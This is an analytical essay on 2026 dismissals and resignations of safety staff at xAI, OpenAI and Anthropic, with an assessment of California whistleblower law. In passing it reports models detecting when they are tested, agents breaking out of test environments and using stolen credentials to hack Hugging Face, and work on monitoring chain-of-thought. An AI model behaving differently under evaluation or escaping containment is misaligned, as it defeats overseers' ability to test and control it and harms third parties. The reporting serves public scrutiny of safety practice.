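No court has ruled on why Google parted with Gebru and Mitchell, or why OpenAI parted with Aschenbrenner. Devin Kim, an engineer whom xAI dismissed in September 2025, has sued the company in a California court. He alleges that it fired him for warning that its chatbot, Grok, was racially biased and could help people make weapons. About four months after Kim's dismissal, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president, after she opposed a plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for discriminating against a male colleague because of his sex, which she denies doing.

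Kim and Beiermeister were each dismissed soon enough after dissenting for the timing to look suspicious. The timing is stronger evidence of retaliation in Kim's case than in Beiermeister's, but it is not conclusive in either.

### Kim's account

Kim sued xAI and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026. SpaceX had acquired xAI in February. Most of the public information about the dismissal comes from the complaint filed by his law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight (*Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX*, 2026), and the complaint gives only his side.

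Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He had first asked to discuss safety with a co-founder and with Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser. He built the software that thousands of workers later used to collect training data and rate models' answers. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to another co-founder, Jimmy Ba. He dates his warnings as follows:

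- In December 2024, after xAI released an image generator, he complained to Hendrycks and Ba that safety had too few resources.
- In January 2025 he told Hendrycks that Grok might give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. He raised similar concerns with Ba.
- In June he and Hendrycks began studying Grok's political bias and its treatment of racial groups. He warned Ba that the model was biased.
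- In July he proposed stronger tests for biological risks, and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions, to Keiran Paster, who led a research team.
- In August he sent the legal department a written report on discrimination in the model. Ba received a copy.
- On Friday 12 September he updated Musk on the bias project.

Kim says Ba answered such concerns with "AI safety is useless" and had earlier said that "AI will kill us all anyway". Ba also resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4 before its release on 9 July 2025. The day before the release, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed bad code. Kim blames clumsy instructions that xAI wrote to counter a supposed bias in the model without fixing the underlying bias. He moved to the safety team full-time that month.

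Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their findings to xAI's leaders in or around the week of 15 September. That Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out" and said they should go their separate ways. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected. Ba had Kim end the call, then fired him. Hendrycks phoned Kim later that night and said he had argued with Ba again and Ba had kept changing his reason for the firing. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and got no reply.

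### The claim about Musk's orders

Kim alleges that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored his directives to do so. Kim's lawyers neither quote nor date any such directive. Their nearest example is from August 2025, when Ba allegedly misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests that European rules required, until Musk intervened. Kim also says Musk wanted xAI's models to reject anything he saw as "woke", a goal Kim links to the Hitler episode, though Musk may have wanted this as well as legal compliance and proper testing.

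Kim can win whether or not Musk ordered any testing, because xAI is responsible for its managers' decisions. The allegation matters more because it could explain Ba's motive. At the meeting on 12 September, Musk told Kim that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric (a scoring guide) used to evaluate xAI's models, and that Ba couldn't. Three days later Ba fired Kim, who could speak to Musk directly.

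That helps Kim, but it also suggests a motive that the law may not forbid. Ba might have resented Kim for making him look ignorant in front of Musk, whatever the subject. That resentment would support a retaliation claim only if Kim's reports of suspected illegality caused it.

### xAI's answer

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the suit, according to the report in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The company does not appear to have given a public reason for the dismissal since, and there was no sign of a court ruling by early December 2026. Lawyers usually tell companies to keep quiet about a pending lawsuit, so the silence is no admission. It does mean that the only explanation available is the one Kim attributes to Ba.

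A New York City Council hearing on 16 October produced little new information. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that the company, now called SpaceXAI, had missed an earlier hearing and sent a witness only after a subpoena. The witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who manages the company's government affairs, testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying.

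Castillo Madrid's answer is surprising, since Kim's suit had been public for four months and Kim testified at the same hearing. But in the remarks that Kang quotes, Menin gave no direct evidence of what Castillo Madrid knew, and Menin was promoting her own bill to reward whistleblowers at AI companies. Even a fully briefed government-affairs manager would know only second-hand why Ba fired Kim.

Kim told the council that only three of xAI's 200 technical employees worked on safety training while he was there. If so, when his lawyers say that most of the safety team left after his dismissal, they may mean two people. Kang reports that Kim also testified that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. His lawyers didn't describe any such pressure in the complaint, and xAI's lawyers will probably ask why.

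### Kim's move to the Center for AI Safety

A week before he sued, Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on the risks of advanced AI. *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) announces the appointment and quotes Hendrycks, the organisation's executive director.

The only other named person who heard any of the dismissal conversation is therefore now Kim's close colleague. The two had also co-written a paper on political manipulation by language models, published in May 2026 and listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research*. An Alex Pan is another co-author, and Kim says a safety-team member of the same name received his findings. If these people testify for Kim, jurors should give their agreement less weight than the same account from three strangers.

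Kim's new job gives him a professional interest in the claim that xAI fired him for defending safety. But he got the job almost nine months after his dismissal, so it can't explain why he complained in 2024 and 2025. Hendrycks also had no obvious financial reason to turn against xAI. He advised the company for a symbolic $1 salary and no equity, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). He was already running CAIS when he advised xAI, so he was never a neutral observer of its safety work, but his views on that work predate Kim's lawsuit.

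Kim's message to Musk on the night of 15 September could help to distinguish what Kim believed at the time from what he argued later, since he wrote it before he had either the job or the lawsuit. If he told Musk that Ba had fired him over the bias findings, the message would show that he believed this from the start, but not that it was true.

Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing, when the company had most reason to avoid bad publicity. He may have chosen the date to press for a settlement, a common tactic whether a plaintiff's case is strong or weak. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a global uproar over Grok's sexual images of real people. Kim's lawyers present this later scandal as proof of his foresight, but the warnings they attribute to him were mostly about bias and weapons.

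### California's burden of proof

Kim's main claim rests on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which forbids employers from retaliating against employees who report suspected violations of the law. Section 1102.6 and the California Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* set out what each side must prove.

Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG. He alleged that his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong shade, so that a retailer would have to sell it off cheaply. He reported this, and PPG later fired him, citing poor performance. A federal judge ruled for PPG under a test common in American employment cases, in which the employee must finally prove that the employer's stated reason is a pretext. The California court held that whistleblowers suing under section 1102.5 don't have to prove pretext. Their cases have two steps:

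1. The employee must show that a protected disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the adverse action. Other, legitimate factors may have contributed too.
2. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons if the employee had made no such disclosure.

"Clear and convincing" means highly probable, which is a much higher standard than likely. Suppose jurors conclude that Kim's reports played some part in his dismissal, but think there is a 60% chance that Ba would have fired him anyway over a failing project. xAI would lose, because 60% isn't highly probable.

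### Whether Kim made a protected disclosure

Kim's reports to Ba and the legal department fit Section 1102.5, which covers reports to a person with authority over the employee or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem (text on FindLaw). *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth, confirms that the section also applies when reporting problems is part of the employee's job. xAI therefore can't defeat the claim by arguing that a member of the safety team was only doing his job. The law also prohibits an employer from retaliating because it believes someone may disclose a violation, so the planned demonstration could count as well.

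The content of his warnings is a bigger problem. Kim needs to have had reasonable cause to believe that his information disclosed a violation of a state or federal statute or of a local, state or federal rule. He doesn't have to prove that xAI broke the law, but showing that Grok was dangerous isn't enough.

On weapons, his lawyers cite the federal crime of giving someone instructions for making explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use them for violence. A company rarely knows that about a chatbot's user. The lawyers write that xAI "knew or had reason to know" of such users, which is a looser standard than the statute's. On racial bias, they quote a California provision that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI, which reads more like a statement of policy than a prohibition. California's whistleblower law for frontier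 developers took effect only in January 2026, too late to apply to Kim.

Consumer law may be a stronger basis for Kim's claim. He says he believed xAI was misrepresenting Grok to customers as safe, unbiased and accurate, and a company can break the law by making a false safety claim even if its product never hurts anyone. But none of the dated warnings in the complaint is about misleading customers. Kim also doesn't say he reported the alleged evasion of European testing, which sounds like the most clearly illegal conduct in the case, and section 1102.5 doesn't cover foreign law.

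Kim's August report is probably the most important document. He sent it to xAI's lawyers, which suggests he saw the bias as a legal problem and not only a technical one. If the report mentions discrimination against users or false statements to customers, he should meet this requirement fairly easily. If it contains only measurements, with no hint of illegality, xAI has a good chance of ending the case on this issue.

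### Whether the reports contributed

Kim's allegations are stronger on causation. Ba knew about several of the complaints, had bluntly dismissed safety work, and fired Kim soon after receiving the written report. If Ba gave several different reasons for the firing in one evening, jurors could infer that he was hiding the real one.

Kim's lawyers write that Ba made and withdrew a series of false accusations at the meeting, but they don't identify any of them. They also don't list the reasons Ba gave Hendrycks or state that Ba knew about the coming demonstration. Ba probably knew about it, since he was Kim's supervisor, and Hendrycks can testify to what Ba told him. A complaint doesn't have to contain all of a plaintiff's evidence, but Kim would have to supply these details at a trial.

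Even the one reason he quotes, that the safety project was "not working out", is ambiguous, because that project was the research into Grok's bias. If Ba meant that Kim's work was slow or poor, he had an ordinary reason to end it. If he meant that he disliked the findings, the reason for the dismissal was nearly the same as the protected disclosure.

A law that took effect in 2024 also helps Kim. When an employer acts against someone within 90 days of protected activity, courts presume retaliation unless the employer rebuts it. The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which also covers reports protected by section 1102.5, and Kim sued under both sections. The 90 days before his dismissal began on 17 June 2025, so they include his July proposals, August report and September meeting with Musk, but not his earlier warnings in December and January. The presumption applies only if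 at least one of the later reports was a protected disclosure, which means it must have concerned a suspected violation.

### What xAI would have to prove

If Kim gets past the first step, xAI will need convincing evidence from before the dismissal. Early-August criticism of his safety work would help. So would a plan to close the project, if Ba drew up that plan before reading the report. A reason that the company first wrote down after 15 September would be much weaker evidence.

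Kim's promotion counts against a claim that he was a poor employee. But xAI promoted him nine months earlier for building tools, and he may have been worse at safety research. xAI could also point out that Hendrycks made many of the same complaints and that Kim doesn't allege xAI punished Hendrycks. That comparison is weak because Hendrycks was an adviser paid $1 and Kim was a full-time employee under Ba.

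Kim also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. His lawyers don't give an amount or a vesting date. Saving money on shares would be a different motive from silencing a critic, but both can be present under California's test, which requires only that his reports contributed to his firing.

### Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI

Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy. In August 2025, Altman said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar" (Fortune, 2025). But in October he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic material, and defended the decision as a matter of users' freedom. Beiermeister opposed the feature, known as adult mode, a position close to Altman's in August.

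OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by The Currency. The company told her it was firing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had "made valuable contributions" and denied firing her over any issue she had raised, as TechSpot also reported.

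Some coverage made the case look more like a safety dispute than the facts support. Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, gave Beiermeister a safety title she didn't hold. Ropek's (2026) headline, *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot’s “adult mode” reportedly fired on discrimination*, identified her by her opposition to the feature. Both details are accurate, but pairing them suggests that one caused the other.

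OpenAI has given a specific reason for dismissing Beiermeister, which xAI has not done in public for Kim. An employer has to take a complaint of sex discrimination seriously, and federal law protects a colleague who makes one in good faith. But an accusation of discrimination, like one of leaking, can also be a convenient reason to remove a critic. The public doesn't know what Beiermeister allegedly did, who investigated it, or what they found. Neither her denial nor OpenAI's statement was made under oath.

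Beiermeister might struggle at the first step of California's test, because an executive who argues that erotica is bad for users or the company is disagreeing about policy. If she warned managers that the feature would unlawfully expose children to sexual material, section 1102.5 could protect her. If she then showed that her warning contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint against her alone. Records of how OpenAI punished other executives for similar conduct would be especially useful.

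### What the timing proves

Ninety days before early January is early to mid-October, around when Altman announced the erotica plan, so California's 90-day period would cover almost any objection Beiermeister made after the announcement. It would also cover the objections of any colleague who argued against adult mode that autumn and left at the new year. The rule helps decide which side must explain itself, but it is a poor measure of how likely retaliation is.

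Kim warned people so often that a dismissal at almost any point that summer would have come soon after a complaint. The timing relative to his planned demonstration is more informative because the demonstration was a single event. Kim had worked on safety full-time for about ten weeks. If Ba was equally likely to fire him in any of those weeks for unrelated reasons, the chance that he would do so in the week of the demonstration was about one in ten. If Ba wanted to prevent the demonstration, the chance might be eight in ten. On those invented figures, the timing is eight times as likely if Ba wanted to prevent the demonstration as it is if he had unrelated reasons.

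The true ratio is probably lower. A manager who thinks a project is failing has a good reason to stop it before his staff present it to the company's leaders, and Musk's awkward question about rubrics may have prompted Ba to review the team's work. If these possibilities raise the chance of this timing without retaliation from one in ten to four in ten, the timing is only twice as likely if Kim's dismissal was retaliatory. That still favours Kim, but he would need the August report, Ba's remarks or the changing explanations to make a strong case.

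No comparable event is public in Beiermeister's case. Her leave also makes the date of her dismissal hard to interpret, since OpenAI may have decided earlier and waited for her to return. The date of her colleague's first complaint would be more useful. If he complained before she opposed adult mode, it would be hard to argue that the charge was invented to punish her opposition, although OpenAI could still have treated her more harshly because of that opposition. If he complained afterwards, the timing would fit both her account and OpenAI's.

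## Public resignations from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

xAI and OpenAI dismissed Kim and Beiermeister. Mrinank Sharma, Zoë Hitzig, Jacob Coxon and David Robinson left by choice in 2026, and each criticised Anthropic, OpenAI or both on the way out. None of the four appears to have accused an employer of retaliation. The public often hears of them alongside people who were punished, partly because of the word "whistleblower". Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, applied it to Coxon and other former employees, saying that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard", according to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*.

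If nobody retaliated against the people who resigned, their allegations matter most. A researcher who thinks a company should stop building more capable AI disagrees with its strategy, which the company can describe honestly even if it is reckless. That is different from accusing the company of a false safety claim, as a researcher could do if they knew it had reported a test it never ran. Test records could settle that accusation, but no document could settle whether the strategy is wise.

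### Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig

Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that he worried about "interconnected crises" beyond AI, felt constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and planned to study poetry. Those pressures could have come from managers overruling a safety team or from ordinary deadlines, so his words are weak evidence of anything Anthropic did, though they are good evidence that he was unhappy with how he was living and working.

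Two days later Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in the New York Times. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT, whose users had confided in it so freely that they had created an "archive of human candor". OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. Hitzig predicted that OpenAI would soon have strong financial reasons to override its own rules, but she did not accuse it of having already done so. Outsiders could check her prediction by measuring whether advertisers' products begin to appear more often in ChatGPT's recommendations.

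Tech Brew presented the two resignations as part of a wave of departures over ethics. The publication also counted Jimmy Ba, who left xAI the same week, but Ba's farewell was friendly, and Kim later accused Ba of firing him for raising safety concerns.

### What Coxon claimed

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and explained why in seven posts on X, where he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly."

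Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different things, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, in his view, understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes a later post in which Coxon said the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

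The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". By his own account, his criticism of Anthropic concerned its strategy and where that strategy would lead.

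In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. This was his most important first-hand claim and the closest he came to saying that the companies mislead the public. It does not amount to alleging a false safety claim, since an executive can hide his fear and still describe every test accurately. It might matter more to investors, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Nolan notes, would have to disclose their risks in a prospectus.

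Coxon also told Mills that models now detect when people are testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model behaves better in tests than in use, a developer could report its test results truthfully and still give a false impression of safety. Coxon could have seen this behaviour himself, but he didn't link it to any particular published result.

Some critics doubted that Coxon had been at Anthropic long enough to judge it. In a reply reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Mills he had been there for four months. paddo repeats that figure but also cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean ten weeks at most. Bremmer's remark does not account for Coxon's years at OpenAI, where he had done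 the same kind of work. But even four months is a short time to learn how a company makes safety decisions, and Coxon's job was to train models, not to test them.

### Anthropic's response and Hubinger's estimate

Anthropic had not responded as a company by the day after the resignation, according to The Next Web. It later told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", paddo reports. On 13 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

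Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* had come out on 12 September. According to paddo, Amodei shared Coxon's concern about AI systems that improve themselves, "including at Anthropic", but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic would set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch; METR has had employee-like access since October. paddo concludes that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem in order to keep control of the solution. That may be too cynical about Amodei's motive, but the two did disagree about the solution. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban and thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

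Two current employees supported Coxon under their own names before Amodei did. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that senior employees were the most worried and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

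Hubinger also judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). This is compatible with his estimate of a 10% risk over ten years, because that risk can come almost entirely from systems not yet built. Headlines that gave only the 10% figure made it easy to think he meant the version of Claude already on sale.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and such estimates change easily. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, but the figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. If rewording a question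 can double the answer, Hubinger's number is better read as meaning that the risk is "far too high to ignore" than as a measurement of it.

There is no public sign that Anthropic punished Hubinger or Marks. This counts in the company's favour, since Hubinger had said publicly that it lacked a plan for the main problem he works on. But Anthropic's chief executive was saying much the same thing within the week, so the criticism was easy to tolerate. The company would probably find it harder to tolerate an employee who produced evidence that a published safety report was wrong.

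### Coxon's testimony

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council with former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the companies work like start-ups, which "move fast, break things, fix them later".

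That description is harsher than what he had told Mills about Anthropic a month earlier. He may have had OpenAI mainly in mind, or the incidents that summer in which both companies' models broke out of test environments into real computer systems. Marks had also cited those break-outs, which are much better evidence than anyone's general impression of a company's culture. They show that containment failed during testing, but not that either company had lied about it, and Fortune reported that both companies announced the incidents themselves.

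Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, told the council that the company welcomed "smart regulation". Menin asked each company to put a number on the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that a chance of 1%, 10% or 20% would be equally unacceptable, and that developers should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people could control it. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". It was more useful than she allowed, because nobody can verify a percentage for human extinction, but OpenAI could be asked to publish its case for each new model, and outsiders could judge its strength.

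The council was considering a bill to give whistleblowers part of any fine imposed on an AI company for breaking the law. Coxon would probably receive nothing under the bill, since he alleged no violation.

### What giving up money shows

Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon told Mills that he left two months short of that. The size of his grant doesn't appear to be public. Nolan reported that Anthropic was hoping for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, so even a small grant could have been worth a lot.

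Coxon's sacrifice helps to answer the accusation that his warning was marketing. Some people argued that talk of world-ending AI makes the companies that build it look powerful and raises their value. Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That was true, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. But he had criticised OpenAI at least as severely, and the kind of ban he suggested would hurt both companies.

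paddo mentions sceptics' finding that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, which suggests that he planned the publicity. People who believe they have an urgent warning usually do try to get it heard, so the planning is compatible with sincerity. So is the attention he has received since, though a prominent campaigner has his own reasons not to change his mind.

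None of this bears much on whether Coxon is right. A researcher who sincerely expects AI to kill everyone will give up her shares even if she has misjudged the danger, and people have given up far more for prophecies that failed. Her sincerity removes one reason to discount her opinion, but its weight still depends on what she knows. Coxon's experience makes him worth hearing on how fast models are improving. He has less standing on whether society could keep control of them, and other experts draw calmer conclusions from the same events. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports security specialists' view that the recorded incidents call for tighter oversight, not panic.

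Giving up nothing is also weak evidence against a critic's credibility. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked there for years and had presumably collected their shares. They may have been just as sincere as Coxon, and they had seen more. Hubinger and Marks gave up nothing, yet their agreement with Coxon is the best corroboration he has.

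### David Robinson

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. According to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

Robinson was the best placed of the four to expose a false safety claim. OpenAI uses his team's reports to tell the public what it tested and found, and he would probably have known if managers had cut an awkward result. "Broken" could describe a company that punishes dissent, rushes its reviews, or has staff who no longer listen to each other, so the word is too general to accuse OpenAI of making a false safety claim.

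OpenAI's reply is just as general, and the public evidence for it is mixed. According to Nolan, both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's break-outs. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Outsiders would learn far more from a draft of one of Robinson's reports, with managers' changes marked, than from either side's description of the culture.

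### Whether to leave or stay

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a scientist who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Coxon had urged researchers only to consider whether to put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning.

The case for leaving is strongest for people like Coxon, whose work makes models more capable. If such a researcher thinks the race is dangerous, her own work adds to the danger. Her departure may achieve little if the company quickly hires someone nearly as good, but it would hurt the company more if many of her colleagues left too. Safety researchers have different reasons to leave. Their presence makes a company look more responsible than it may be, and while they stay, their pay rises with the valuation of the business they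 are supposed to restrain. Anyone who leaves can also speak more freely, within the limits of any agreements she has signed.

Those who stay can answer that somebody has to do the safety work, and that their replacements might care less about it. They also keep their access, while a former employee's knowledge goes out of date within months. If everyone who worries about safety resigned, the companies would lose the people most likely to notice a false safety claim and object to it.

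Staff can also apply pressure together from inside. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, some of them senior, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. By mid-September Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said that development needed to slow. The letter may have contributed, but so may the break-outs and Coxon's resignation, which happened between the letter and these statements or around the same time. Agreeing that everyone should slow down also doesn't commit any company to doing so.

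Anthropic was founded on a version of the argument for staying. Its founders left OpenAI and built a competitor, and according to Coxon, its staff now believe that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This reasoning is weak because every developer can use it about the others. Daniel Kokotajlo rejected the national version of this argument at the council hearing. BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’* quotes him arguing that Americans should not let their own companies risk people's lives even if China might later do the same. His position follows if a slower American effort would reduce the total risk, but the people who stay have a better case if it would only change who takes the risk.

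The case for safety staff staying at a company depends largely on whether they change its decisions. Staying has achieved something if they have delayed releases or forced the company to add tests. If they have been losing those arguments for years, they are mainly helping the company's reputation. Confidentiality rules stop most of them from telling outsiders how much influence they have had.

### "Not a safe AI company"

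On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

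The range of signers is striking because accelerationists and safety researchers agree on so little. They may have signed for different reasons, some because they think Anthropic is dangerous and others because they think it is hypocritical. Pearl, Pinker and Tegmark are eminent outsiders, so their signatures are evidence of informed opinion about Anthropic's public conduct, not of what happens inside the company. The Center for AI Safety has its own connections to a competitor, xAI, through Hendrycks and Kim, but it isn't obvious how these would bias it.

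Amodei had already given Anthropic's main answer to the charge about self-improving AI in his September essay. He wrote that companies' work on it worried him, including Anthropic's, and proposed managing the danger by pacing the work without stopping it. The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a company that believes the work is dangerous should continue it. Coxon had the same disagreement about strategy with his employer.

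The dropped commitment is more serious for anyone who relies on safety claims. Anthropic had told the public that it would pause under certain conditions, whatever its competitors did, and then openly withdrew the promise. The withdrawal doesn't show that the promise was insincere when made, but people who had trusted Anthropic because of it, including some who went to work there, lost a reason to trust the company.

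## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three replied that they had been doing their jobs, and that the dismissals would scare former colleagues away from raising concerns or working with outside experts. Both sides have given more detail than is usual in these disputes, but none of their public statements were made under oath.

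### The researchers and their work

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni published in October, describes their work at the company. Korbak and Balesni worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well people can spot misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Korbak had helped write OpenAI's safety strategy and looked for the cause of a drop in monitorability in its Astra models. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and tested OpenAI's models for misaligned behaviour.

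Wang helped run OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development, and the staff letter of July 2026 made the term popular. According to the three researchers, 394 of the letter's signers worked at OpenAI.

Korbak and Balesni also took part in the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had broken out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to hack into Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

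In a September letter to Altman, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected that METR's investigators had only six days of supervised access, could not see all of the models' output, and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. With so little time, METR probably relied a good deal on what Korbak told it. He was therefore valuable to the inquiry, and also well placed to tell METR more than OpenAI had agreed to share.

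### From the phone check to the public dispute

The main events ran as follows:

- On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about concerns over OpenAI's ability to monitor its latest Astra model.
- On 12 September Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
- About a week before the dismissals, OpenAI reportedly asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. It found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, on the encrypted messaging app Signal.
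- Between 28 September and 1 October OpenAI dismissed all three.
- On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals.
- On 7 October an OpenAI research leader sent staff a memo about the case.
- On 8 October the three published their letter, and each posted a separate account on X.
- On 9 October OpenAI replied on X.

The dismissals appear to have taken place between Monday 28 September and Thursday 1 October. They can't have come after the Journal's report, which was published on 1 October. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, wrote on Monday 5 October that they had happened the week before. The three researchers used the phrase "last week" in their letter, which OpenAI had received by 7 October, since the memo of that date responds to its recommendations. OpenAI used the same phrase on 9 October. Press reports can make the dismissals look later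 than they were, because the ABC News headline "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers" appeared on 9 October and articles about the Signal chats came out after that.

The Wall Street Journal did not name the researchers at first and later added their names, citing anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The researchers wrote that they had not told the press. OpenAI's statement of 1 October, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), referred to them only as "these individuals". Another OpenAI statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), used their first names, but by then they had identified themselves. It is unclear who told the Journal.

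### Talking to METR and other outsiders

Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI fired him "because of the way I communicated with METR". In a post quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said the company told him this verbally, gave no other reason, and didn't say what he had told METR that was wrong. Forlini (2026) adds in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that he was meeting OpenAI's head of safety, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

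That answer is good if OpenAI objected to his talking to METR at all, but weaker if it objected to how he did it. A bank employee whose job is to deal with auditors can still break the rules by sending them a customer's file from a private account.

In their letter, the researchers wrote more cautiously that Korbak had "made every effort" to follow the policies "as they then stood", and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies during the investigation. If so, OpenAI will find it hard to show that he broke a clear rule about talking to METR. It could still rely on its general confidentiality rules, which presumably already applied at the time of the incident.

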